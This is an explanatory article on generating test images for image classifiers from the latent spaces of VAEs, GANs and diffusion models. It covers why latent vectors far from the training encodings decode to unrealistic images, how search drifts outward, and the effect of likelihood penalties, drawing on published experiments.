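# Out-of-distribution latent samples and the realism of generated test images

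## How is a test image made from a latent vector?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on labelled images kept out of training. These images are expensive to collect, and they expose few errors because a well-trained classifier labels nearly all of them correctly. Testers therefore also make their own images. In latent-space test generation, they use a second neural network, a generative model, to turn lists of numbers into images, and they search for lists whose images the classifier mislabels. Each list is a latent vector, the set of all possible lists is the latent space, and the classifier is the system under test.

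### Why testers leave pixel space

A search could also work directly on pixels. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 possible values per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, and almost none of them shows a digit. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) puts the chance of drawing a realistic image at random from this space close to zero.

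A guided search over pixels can meet its target without producing a realistic image. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) ran the same simple search twice, once on pixels and once on the latent vector of a model trained on digits. Both runs started from random values and aimed for an image with a chosen degree of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training images. The two runs scored about equally well, but the pixel run produced something like television static, while the latent run produced a shape that passes for a digit. Kang and colleagues judged this difference by eye and did not measure it.

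Tools such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz also avoid static, by starting from a real, labelled image and altering its pixels slightly. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, argue that these tools may only produce images close to the ones they start from. DeepJanus instead redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves the control points. This requires a good geometric description of the subject, and Riccio and Tonella found none for ordinary photographs. A latent space is attractive because it needs no hand-made description and still gives access to images that nobody has photographed or drawn.

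### The variational autoencoder

The simplest way to get a latent space is with an autoencoder, which consists of two networks in series. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training only compares the rebuilt image with the original, so the encoder can put the training images into isolated clusters. A vector from the empty region between two clusters then decodes to meaningless output, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out. This hardly matters for image compression, where nobody decodes such vectors, but a search program will decode them.

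*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), an attempt to fill these gaps. Its encoder turns each image into a small cloud of latent vectors, described by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. During training, the program draws one vector from the cloud, z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from z. Neighbouring vectors must therefore decode to similar images, at least within a cloud. Training also pulls the clouds toward a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard normal, in which every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

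The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms for each image:

loss = reconstruction error + KL(cloud ‖ prior)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only when they are equal. For a normal cloud and a standard normal prior, each coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The KL term is 0 for a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the mean to 3 raises it to 4.5, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 while the mean stays at 0 raises it to about 1.8. The KL term therefore discourages clouds that are far from the origin or very narrow. The reconstruction term has the opposite effect, because the decoder can rebuild an image most exactly when its cloud is narrow and far from all the others. If the KL term were reduced to 0 for every image, every cloud would coincide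 with the prior and the latent vector would carry no information about the image. Training reaches a compromise between the two terms, and the training encodings together are not guaranteed to fill the prior.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the negative of the same loss is also a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the image. Computing the exact probability would require an integral over all latent vectors, which is impractical for a neural decoder.

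After training, the tester can draw a vector from the prior and decode it without using the encoder. Byun and colleagues illustrate the result with a latent space of two coordinates. Images of the same digit have encodings close to each other, and the encodings of fours and nines partly overlap. A vector from the overlap may decode to a figure that looks like both. Such images interest testers because a classifier may well get them wrong, though a person may also be unable to name the digit. Working models have more coordinates. Byun and colleagues used 32 for MNIST, and Kang and colleagues used 400 in their experiments.

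An ordinary VAE produces an image without a label. A conditional VAE takes the class label as an additional input. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015) developed an early one in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*. Byun and colleagues give the label to both the encoder and the decoder during training. The tester then chooses a label, say 4, and a latent vector, and the decoder should produce a four whose slant, thickness and other features depend on the vector. Their system stacks two conditional VAEs, the second of which generates latent vectors for the first. The decoder can still produce an image that does not match the label, and Byun and colleagues had people check the output and discard such images.

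### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) reaches the same end without an encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator G, which does the decoder's job, turns a latent vector z from the prior into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise the average of

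log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real image, and adjusts G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They prove that with unlimited capacity the contest has its optimum where generated and real images follow the same distribution and D gives ½ everywhere, but they claim no such guarantee for actual networks.

A basic GAN has no encoder, so its training images have no latent vectors. A tester therefore cannot measure how far a vector lies from the training encodings and can only compare it with the prior. A GAN also gives no explicit probability for an image. Its advantage is picture quality, and several recent test generators use StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts z into an intermediate latent vector w and builds the image from that. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili,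 Weißl and Stocco, 2026) bases its experiments on Mimicry, a tool that searches among these intermediate vectors with a StyleGAN that also accepts a class label.

The standard form of diffusion model goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training adds a little random noise to an image over many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise that the network estimates. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) found that the starting noise, the apparent counterpart of a latent vector, affects only the composition of the picture in the text-guided models she examined, and that a small change in the noise can abruptly produce a completely different image. The text prompt and the network's internal states at each step contribute the rest.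 She concludes that no single layer of these models determines the whole output as the latent vector does in a VAE or GAN. The tester therefore has to decide what to search.

### The search loop

A test case is an image together with an expected label, and the label is the harder part to obtain. With a conditional decoder, the label is the class the tester asked for. Otherwise, the tester starts from a real image with a known label and assumes that the label still applies after moderate changes to the image's latent vector.

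Suppose the tester wants images of a five that the classifier gets wrong. The program encodes a real five, or draws a vector from the prior and gives the decoder the label 5. It decodes the vector and passes the image to the classifier, which returns a probability for each of the ten digits. The program then computes a score, such as the probability of "5" minus the highest probability among the other digits. A lower score means the classifier is closer to an error, and a score below zero means it has made one. Next, the program changes the vector. In Kang and colleagues' version, it adds a random number from the standard normal distribution to a single coordinate, decodes again, keeps the change if the score has dropped, and goes on to the next coordinate. When the score falls below zero, the program adds the image to the test suite with "5" as its expected label and counts it as a failure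 of the classifier.

Other tools score images and move vectors differently. Byun and colleagues score an image by the classifier's uncertainty, which they estimate by running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off. They move a swarm of vectors at once. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents LATTE, which shifts a starting vector towards an "anchor" from another class.

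To collect 1,000 misclassified MNIST images, before anyone had checked what the images showed, Byun and colleagues had to generate 300,256 images by random drawing and 3,324 by search. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing instead of digits, the figures were 12,128 and 3,617. Search still took longer, at nearly 18 minutes compared with less than 6 on MNIST, because each uncertainty estimate takes many runs of the classifier. Search is more worthwhile when failures are rare or images are slow to generate.

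### Valid, realistic, correctly labelled, in-distribution

Whether a failure found in this way is worth anything depends on the image, and here several properties are easily run together.

Riccio and Tonella define an image as valid if "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". Validity therefore depends on the task. A photograph of a car is not valid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still return the name of some animal.

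The car image is also perfectly realistic, because it is a real image. Riccio and Tonella give an example of the opposite case, a digitally modified dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people may still recognise as an animal. A stylised drawing of a dog is another example. Such images are valid but lack realism.

Label preservation means that the image still shows the expected class. Riccio and Tonella ran SINVAD on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 5 as the expected label throughout. Human assessors read one of the resulting images as a "1". The image is valid and looks like a real house number. A classifier that predicts "1" is therefore correct, and the test records an error only because the expected label no longer matches the image.

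The last property, being in-distribution, means being probable under a reference distribution, which has to be named. For an image, the reference is normally the distribution of the training images. For a latent vector, it may be the prior or the distribution of the training encodings, and a vector can be probable under one and improbable under the other. Riccio and Tonella's study has examples of in-distribution images that are invalid and of valid images that are out-of-distribution. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SINVAD produced patchworks of unrelated fragments. Two automatic validators accepted these because a VAE trained on the training set could rebuild them well, but human assessors saw no real object in them. On house numbers, DeepJanus produced black-and-white digits unlike anything in the colour photographs of the training set. The validators rejected all or nearly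 all of these, yet people could read many of them. The patchworks are in-distribution only by the validators' measure, and a better estimate of the image distribution might have excluded them.

What counts as a fault depends on the property chosen. Byun and colleagues require a fault-revealing image to be in-distribution, which on a strict reading would exclude the black-and-white house numbers. They could not test this automatically, so they asked people whether each image-label pair was valid.

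### The problem

The score in the search loop depends on the classifier's output and does not take into account what the image shows. The classifier must return one of its labels for any array of pixels of the right size, even if the image shows nothing recognisable. Byun and colleagues' MNIST classifier was right on 99.15% of its validation images, so errors on readable digits are hard to find. On an unrecognisable image, there is no particular reason for the label to match the expected one. If the labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, nine in ten such images would count as failures. The real proportion will differ, and Merabishvili and colleagues show a generated digit that people judged invalid although the classifier returned the expected label. Still, a search that rewards errors can easily find them wherever the decoder stops producing digits. Byun and colleagues warn that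 a search for uncertainty alone may settle on vectors far from the regions where the training encodings are concentrated, and that images decoded from those vectors may look unrealistic.

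## Why do some latent vectors decode to unrealistic images?

Byun and colleagues base their warning on distance from the training encodings. In a latent space with two coordinates, the encodings form a round patch, and the decoder has had no training outside it. But test generators use dozens or hundreds of coordinates. In those spaces, the middle of the region is almost empty and the rest has gaps, so a tester who wants to use distance has to decide where to measure it from.

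### Where draws from the prior fall

Suppose a program draws a latent vector z with d coordinates from a standard normal prior. Its distance from the origin is its norm, ‖z‖, and

‖z‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. The norm is therefore close to √d. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, also derive its spread. For values near d, taking the square root divides small deviations by 2√d, which turns the standard deviation √(2d) of the squared norm into √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. (Their example for the normal distribution gives a variance of 1, but their own formula yields ½.) The spread stays the same as d grows, so the draws come to occupy a band that is thin compared with its distance from the origin. This band is the typical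 shell. The exact distribution of the norm gives these values:

| Coordinates d | √d | Mean norm | Standard deviation of the norm | Middle 95% of draws | Share of draws within distance 1 of the origin | Density at the origin divided by density at distance √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.23 to 2.72 | 39% | 2.7 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.70 | 2.63 to 5.37 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 |
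| 512 | 22.63 | 22.62 | 0.71 | 21.2 to 24.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹¹¹ |

The last two columns show that the origin has the highest density of any point, yet with 512 coordinates practically no draw comes near it. This happens because density measures probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the origin. The volume of a thin layer at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1), while the density falls in proportion to exp(−r²/2). Their product is largest at r = √(d − 1), which is almost the same as √d for large d.

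*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a normal distribution over images whose mean is a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density of any image, but samples from the distribution never resemble it.

A latent vector can thus be unusual under the prior because it is either too close to the origin or too far from it. The norm also does not depend on direction, so two vectors on opposite sides of the shell have the same norm and density, whatever images they decode to.

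### Gaps between the training encodings

A vector on the typical shell is an ordinary draw from the prior. The decoder of a VAE, however, learned from the training encodings, and these follow a different distribution. The encoder turns each of the N training images xₙ into a cloud q(z | xₙ), and the average of all the clouds is the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = (1/N) · [q(z | x₁) + … + q(z | x_N)].

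*Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) points out that the KL term acts on each image's latent distribution separately and puts no explicit constraint on the mixture of these distributions, which can break up into well-separated groups.

Suppose a latent space has a single coordinate, and the encoder places one kind of image around −0.95 and another around +0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The distribution of all the encodings, called the aggregate posterior, then has mean 0 and variance 0.99. It would pass the quick check in *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) that the mean should be 0 and the variance 1. But at 0, where the prior density is highest, the density of the encodings is about 45 times lower than the prior's. A region that is probable under the prior but improbable under the aggregate posterior is called a prior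 hole. According to *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018), a decoder almost never encounters vectors from a hole during training.

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, measured the mismatch. They start from an identity that splits the KL term, averaged over the training images, into two parts:

average KL(cloud ‖ prior) = KL(aggregate posterior ‖ prior) + mutual information.

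The mutual information is the amount that a latent vector reveals about which image it came from. For a VAE trained on coloured MNIST digits, Rosca and colleagues report an average KL term of 23.34 and a mismatch of 12.3. For one trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, the values are 112.37 and 100.3. (All are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

The mutual information for a set of N images cannot exceed ln N, which is 11.0 for the 60,000 digits and 12.0 for the 162,770 faces. In their results, subtracting the mismatch from the average KL term gives a mutual information of 11.0 for the digits and 12.1 for the faces, so both models are at the limit, up to estimation error. A latent vector from one of the clouds therefore identifies its training image almost uniquely, which means the clouds hardly overlap. On a fine scale, most of the prior lies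 between clouds. Many draws from the prior still decode to passable images, so the decoder must work across small gaps, and low density under the aggregate posterior does not prove that an image will be bad.

Better reconstruction can widen the gap. Rosca and colleagues trained the same network with two models of pixel noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The noise model that allowed sharper reconstructions raised the mismatch from 44.7 to 256.7, because the encoder had to store more about each image. Using clouds of a more flexible shape did not reduce the mismatch. A heavier KL term is not an easy fix either. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) explains that it usually causes posterior collapse, in which some coordinates match the prior but no longer carry any information about the image.

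### What the gaps do to the images

To find unrealistic images, Rosca and colleagues drew vectors from the prior, computed the density of each under the aggregate posterior, and decoded the ones with the lowest values. The digits had thickened strokes, and the faces and CIFAR-10 pictures had strong white backgrounds. In a two-dimensional projection of the latent space, these vectors were scattered throughout the prior. The images were stranger when the vectors were selected from more draws, but even a small number of draws included vectors that decoded to abnormal images.

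A thick digit is still a digit, though. Rosca and colleagues found similar images in the training set and concluded that they were just rare there. A readable digit with an unusual stroke is a good test case, and a rule that bans every thinly covered region of the latent space would exclude it.

Aneja, Schwing and colleagues (2020), in *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors*, measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares generated images with real ones, using the statistics of features that a trained image network extracts from both, and a lower score is better. Their main experiments use NVAE, a large VAE with 20 or 30 groups of latent variables for photographs. They compared three sources of latent vectors for its decoder: the prior, the encodings of real images, and a corrected prior. To correct the prior, they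 trained a small classifier to distinguish latent vectors drawn from the prior from encodings of real images. They used the classifier's output to estimate how many times more probable a vector is under the aggregate posterior than under the prior. They then drew 5,000 candidates from the prior and picked one at random, with probability proportional to this ratio. In NVAE they did this separately for each group.

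| Images | FID, vectors from the prior | FID, corrected prior | FID, encodings of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels | 13.48 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.71 | 24.08 | 2.67 |
| CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 pixels | 40.26 | 24.79 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the decoder generates new images, because each reconstruction is nearly a copy of a real photograph and the whole batch has the variety of the real set. The middle column is a fairer comparison because its images are new. Aneja and colleagues left the decoder unchanged, so the improvement over the prior comes only from the choice of latent vectors. The improvement also grows with the number of candidates. On the small CelebA images, FID improved from 11.75 when choosing among 5 candidates to 6.76 when choosing among 500.

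A network's small size can matter more than gaps between the prior and the aggregate posterior. In a much smaller VAE, the FID on CelebA was 48.12 with vectors from the prior and 36.01 with vectors from the aggregate posterior, so a perfect match between the two distributions would have removed only about a quarter of the score. The rest came from a network too small to reconstruct its own training images well. FID describes a whole batch, so these figures don't show what share of images a person would reject.

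### The two-stage VAE

Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, give a theoretical reason why training leaves a mismatch. Real images lie on a surface within the space of all pixel values, and this surface has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A VAE assigns a density to the whole space. Training can raise the density on the surface without limit by shrinking the noise that the model assumes around each decoded image, which drives the loss towards minus infinity. This can happen even if the model spreads its probability wrongly along the surface, so a VAE can generate the right set of images but make some much too common and others much too rare. If the data filled the whole space, only the correct distribution would reach the lowest loss.

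Their repair adds a second VAE that works in the latent space, which the encoded data do fill. The first VAE is an ordinary one trained on images. The second is much smaller and is trained on the latent vectors that the first produces from the training images. To generate an image, the program draws a vector u from a standard normal distribution. The second decoder turns u into a latent vector z, and the first decoder turns z into an image. The vectors z should now follow the distribution of the training encodings instead of the prior. Byun and colleagues' stacked system is a version of this with class labels.

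Dai and Wipf report FID scores comparable to those of at least some GANs under neutral test conditions. The comparison by Aneja and colleagues, which takes these scores from earlier work, is less favourable: the small VAE on CelebA scored 48.12 without a second stage and slightly worse, 49.70, with one. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, use a simpler repair, fitting a new density to the encodings after training and sampling from that. In the same comparison, their own autoencoder reached 40.95 with a mixture of ten normal distributions as the fitted density. Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, still name prior holes as one reason for blurry and inconsistent images, and propose another learned prior.

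The second stage has two limits that matter for testing. First, Dai and Wipf's proofs assume that the images form a single connected surface that could be stretched smoothly into ordinary flat space, but images of ten different digits may well form separate pieces. Giving the label to both stages, as Byun and colleagues do, should reduce this problem, because the images of one class are more likely to be connected. Second, the repair applies only to random draws. A search that moves u can still carry it to regions where the second decoder was not trained, and the resulting vector z may then be as far from what the first decoder was trained on as before.

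### How a decoder fills in the unknown

Training adjusts a decoder's weights to give the right output for the latent vectors it receives, but does not directly constrain its output for other vectors. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a vector sampled from a VAE's prior can therefore land in a region not covered in training, and the decoded image is then out-of-distribution.

The decoder is a continuous function, so a small step in latent space changes the image only a little, and vectors between two clouds decode to intermediate images. An image between two sixes is probably another six, but one between a four and a nine may be ambiguous. Ghosh and colleagues regard the smoothing effect of the encoder's noise as a key benefit of VAE training, but smoothing does not guarantee that the intermediate images are realistic.

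The decoder has to extrapolate when a latent vector lies beyond the outermost ones seen in training. Many decoders consist of layers that multiply and add, with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far from the origin, the output of such layers grows roughly in proportion to the length of the latent vector. The last layer then squeezes this output into the permitted range of pixel values, so a very long vector puts many pixels at the top or bottom of the range. Leśniak and colleagues found that long latent vectors in a GAN gave highly colour-saturated, unrealistic pictures, and they suggest this mechanism as the cause.

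A GAN's generator trains on draws from the prior itself, so it has no holes in the VAE's sense, but it has a related defect when the real images fall into separate classes. The prior is connected and the generator is continuous, so the set of images it can produce is also connected. Any path from a vector that gives a four to a vector that gives a seven must therefore pass through vectors that give something in between, even if no real image looks like that. The discriminator penalises such images, and the generator can respond by making the transition more abrupt, but a network of finite size with finite weights can only make it so steep.

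Suppose the latent vectors that decode to unrealistic images between two classes form a strip 0.1 wide through the origin. This strip contains about 4% of all draws from a standard normal prior, whatever the number of coordinates, and every further boundary between classes adds another strip. Random sampling lands in these strips only occasionally, but a search for images that confuse the classifier is likely to end in one, since the classifier's output has to change somewhere between the classes. A GAN that takes the class label as an input does not need strips between classes, because the label jumps from one value to the next, but it still needs them between separate groups within a class, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

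### How a search drifts outward

Even a search that starts on the typical shell tends to leave it. Each mutation in Kang and colleagues' search adds a standard normal number ε to one coordinate zᵢ. As ε has mean 0 and does not depend on zᵢ,

E[(zᵢ + ε)²] = E[zᵢ²] + E[ε²] = E[zᵢ²] + 1,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Each mutation adds 1 to the expected squared norm, whichever coordinate it changes. If the search starts from a draw from the prior and keeps m mutations regardless of their score, the expected squared norm rises from d to d + m. This is a calculation from the mutation rule alone, not a measurement of any tool.

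With the 400 coordinates that Kang and colleagues used, the shell has a radius of 20. About 90 kept mutations move a typical vector to 22.1, three standard deviations beyond the middle of the shell. Mutating every coordinate once and keeping every mutation moves it to √800, or about 28.3, nearly twelve standard deviations out. With 16 coordinates, about 21 kept mutations move a typical vector three standard deviations out. Vectors drift outward because a random step in a space with many coordinates is almost always nearly perpendicular to the line from the origin, and a perpendicular step from the surface of a sphere ends outside it.

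The calculation leaves out the effect of selection. The search keeps only some mutations and stops at the first error. A fragile classifier may misclassify an image after a few mutations, long before the drift matters. With a robust classifier, the search runs longer, and if the classifier errs more often on images from outside the shell, selection adds to the drift. Checking where the search ended is therefore more important when the classifier is robust.

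Other moves shorten the vector. Each coordinate of the midpoint between two independent draws has variance ½, so the midpoint's norm is close to √(d/2). With 512 coordinates, this is 16, more than nine standard deviations inside the shell. A tool that moves a starting vector in a straight line towards one from another class, as LATTE's anchors suggest it does, would take the vector through this nearly empty interior.

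### Faces from untrained regions

Leśniak and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce earlier reports that vectors from the interior decode to bad images, as the simple account implies they should. They used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on CelebA with a standard normal prior of 100 coordinates. Vectors close to the origin decoded to images that looked like faces, even with 200 coordinates, though these images were noisy. Interior vectors began to decode to faces only late in training, which suggests that some of the earlier reports came from networks that were too weak or whose training was stopped too soon. When they drew vectors from a normal distribution with a smaller variance, which puts the vectors inside the shell, the faces were clearly recognisable but less varied than usual.

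They then enlarged the untrained regions. In one experiment, they set 50 randomly chosen coordinates of every training vector to zero, then decoded vectors with all 100 coordinates active, scaled to the same norm. They judged the faces about as good as those from the training distribution. In another, they set the last 50 coordinates to zero throughout training, then decoded vectors in which only those 50 were active. These vectors are orthogonal to everything the generator had received in training, but they also produced sensible images. Image quality broke down when the combined input raised the activity in the network too much, for example when they tripled the untrained part and added it to an ordinary vector.

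Leśniak and colleagues attribute the phenomenon to the architecture and the training procedure, but say they cannot explain it further. The way training updates weights partly explains the last experiment. Training does not correct a weight whose input is always zero, so the weights attached to the 50 unused coordinates must have kept their random starting values. The first layer therefore produced an essentially random pattern, which the later layers turned into a face. In that generator, much of what makes the output look like a face evidently comes from the later layers and does not depend on the latent vector resembling those used in training.

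This evidence comes from one architecture and mainly one kind of image, and Leśniak and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. Faces in CelebA are also unusually uniform, with eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same place, so the generator can default to an obvious average, which a data set of ten unrelated classes would not have. Even so, the experiments refute the general claim that a decoder must fail wherever it had no training.

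### Foreign images from ordinary-looking vectors

The opposite case, where a latent vector resembles an ordinary draw from the prior but decodes to an image outside the generator's subject, is worse for a tester. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) looked for such vectors in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*. They trained DCGANs on CIFAR-10, on house numbers and on digits with coloured backgrounds. Their targets were 128 images from other collections, including handwritten characters, faces, shoes, and photographs of classes that are not in CIFAR-10.

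For each target, their program started from a random latent vector and changed it step by step to reduce

difference between decoded image and target + penalty on the moments of z.

The penalty compares the averages of the vector's coordinates and of their second, third and fourth powers with the values expected for a standard normal distribution. The expected average of the squares is 1, which corresponds to a norm of exactly √d, so the penalty keeps the search close to the typical shell. Pasquini and colleagues then applied a standard statistical test to the coordinates, set to reject 5% of genuine draws. All the constructed vectors passed with a normal prior, and at least 99% passed with a uniform prior, both higher than the 95% expected for genuine draws.

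The generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers reproduced all the targets recognisably, and more coordinates made the copies more accurate. For CIFAR-10 and a normal prior, the mean squared error fell from 0.0106 with 100 coordinates to 0.0037 with 512, which are typical errors per pixel of about 10% and 6% of the full range. Giving the generator a class label did not prevent the attack. Pasquini and colleagues could still reproduce every target under each of the ten labels, although less exactly, so a generator given the label "frog" could return a shoe.

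The generator trained on coloured digits failed to copy the targets. Pasquini and colleagues link this to the low variety of its training images, because the error fell as variety rose across their three data sets. GANs built on a residual network, an architecture in which layers add corrections to their input, also resisted copying the targets, even after training on CIFAR-10. The danger therefore depends on the generator and is probably smaller for a digit model than for a model of varied photographs.

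These vectors are extremely rare among random draws, since otherwise the generators would produce shoes in normal use. Pasquini and colleagues found them by searching specifically for a shoe. A test generator instead searches for a classifier error and usually stops at the first one, so the experiments do not show how often it would arrive at a foreign image. They do show that any search can reach such images, at the distance from the origin expected of a random draw, if its score happens to improve in their direction, and a test generator would score a shoe labelled "frog" very highly.

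### Distance as a predictor of realism

A latent vector's distance from the origin, or norm, is informative mainly when it is far above √d. A norm that large is a good reason to distrust an image, at least with decoders like those Leśniak and colleagues used. They expect the largest norm that still gives sensible images to depend on the norms seen in training, so testers have to find the limit for each model. A norm far below √d suggests a loss of variety more than a loss of realism. The norm is useless for judging realism on the shell near √d, where a careful search should stay, because the prior treats all directions alike. No rule based on the prior's density can therefore separate Pasquini and colleagues' shoes from the frogs.

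If the model has an encoder, the density of the training encodings (the aggregate posterior) is a better guide to realism than the prior density. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) compares two densities on sequences of images decoded from points between pairs of encodings. The standard normal prior gave high values to all the images, including ones that were hard to interpret. A flexible density learned together with the VAE gave high values to the good images and low values to the uninterpretable ones. The comparison covers only six sequences. Computing the aggregate posterior exactly is also slow, because each vector requires a pass over the whole training set (*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, 2024), so a search would have to use a fitted approximation.

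Even with a good density estimate, a tester will reject some valid images and accept some unrealistic ones. Rosca and colleagues' thick digits came from regions of very low density but were still digits. The small VAE in Aneja and colleagues' comparison produced poor images even from the encodings of its own training set. None of these studies asked people to label images at increasing distances, so there is no measured curve relating distance to the chance that an image is valid.

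## What does a penalty on unlikely latent vectors do?

A tester can discourage the search from drifting by adding a likelihood penalty to its score, a term that worsens the score of improbable latent vectors. The search can still go anywhere, but an improbable vector must now produce enough extra error or uncertainty to offset the penalty.

### The plausibility term

Byun and colleagues use two points in a two-dimensional latent space to show why a penalty is needed. The density of the standard normal prior is 0.0585 at (1, 1) and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ at (3, 3), about 3,000 times lower. A search that only maximises the classifier's uncertainty does not account for this difference and may end at (3, 3). *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) describes the same problem in a search that does not involve a classifier, where the goal is to find the latent vector whose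 image best matches a given picture. Without a constraint, this search ends in regions of low likelihood, and the image looks unrealistic.

Byun and colleagues' score has two parts. The first is the uncertainty objective,

o₁(u) = (e^σ − 1) / (e^σ + 1),

where u is the latent vector and σ is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded image. The formula squeezes any σ into the range from 0 to 1. An uncertainty of 0.1 gives 0.05, and an uncertainty of 1 gives 0.46. The second part, which they call sample plausibility, is a sum over the d coordinates:

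o₂(u) = e^(−u₁²) + e^(−u₂²) + … + e^(−u_d²).

The search looks for a vector u with a high weighted sum, w₁·o₁(u) + w₂·o₂(u). Byun and colleagues set the weights by trial so that the search improves both terms equally, but they do not report the values.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation. Each vector in the swarm, called a particle, starts at a random point with some velocity. At every step, the program adjusts that velocity based on the particle's current motion, the best point it has visited and the best point any particle has visited. The particles first sweep across the space and then gather around high-scoring points. Because the method only compares scores, it does not need their gradient.

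### Results on four image collections

Byun and colleagues trained generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet, a collection of runway images from an industrial partner. The TaxiNet classifier reports how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the centre line. Only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images, reached the testing stage. The CIFAR-10 generator produced images so blurred that the objects were not always recognisable, and they could not reliably generate realistic runway images either. The FID of random samples, where lower is better, was 8.8 for MNIST and 23.9 for Fashion-MNIST, but 91.5 for CIFAR-10 and 157.7 for TaxiNet. A penalty on unlikely vectors cannot fix poor images from a decoder that produces them even from ordinary vectors, so these experiments do not show how well the plausibility term would work on photographs.

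For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they computed the FID of the 1,000 misclassified images from the search and of the 1,000 from random sampling. People then checked every image-label pair, spending about two seconds on each.

| Images | Method | Valid among 1,000 misclassified | FID | Valid failures per 1,000 images generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Search with plausibility term | 310 | 31.1 | 93 |
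| MNIST | Random drawing | 663 | 29.4 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Search with plausibility term | 542 | 66.9 | 150 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random drawing | 687 | 69.7 | 57 |

The last column is calculated from their counts. Search used generated images more efficiently, but more of its failures were invalid. On MNIST, people rejected more than two thirds of them. Byun and colleagues conclude that steering the search towards uncertainty made the images less realistic despite the plausibility term. Since their images were easy to generate, they judge random sampling the better method, at least with this score. The FID would not have revealed the problem on Fashion-MNIST, where it was slightly better for search.

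Byun and colleagues did not run a second search with w₂ set to 0, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the plausibility term. They also do not report how far from the origin the search ended, or how many images people rejected as unrealistic and how many because the label was wrong. People may also reject an image that is ambiguous between two classes even if its latent vector is likely, and a penalty on unlikely vectors would not prevent that.

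Byun and colleagues found that using as few latent coordinates as possible without losing image quality was a key to getting in-distribution images from their search, although Dai and Wipf had argued that a VAE learns to ignore unnecessary coordinates.

### Why one extreme coordinate costs so little

The coordinates of a standard normal vector are independent, so its density is a product with one factor for each coordinate. A single tiny factor makes the whole product tiny. The plausibility term adds the factors instead of multiplying them, so a coordinate far from 0 only loses its own contribution, which is at most 1. (Byun and colleagues also leave out the ½ in the exponent, which makes each curve narrower but does not affect the argument. They give the maximum of the term as 1, which is true of one coordinate. The sum reaches d at the origin.)

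This can rank vectors in the wrong order even when they have only two coordinates. The point (0, 3) scores 1.00 and the point (1, 1) scores 0.74, although the prior density at (0, 3) is 33 times lower. These and the following scores were calculated from the formula, not measured by running the tool.

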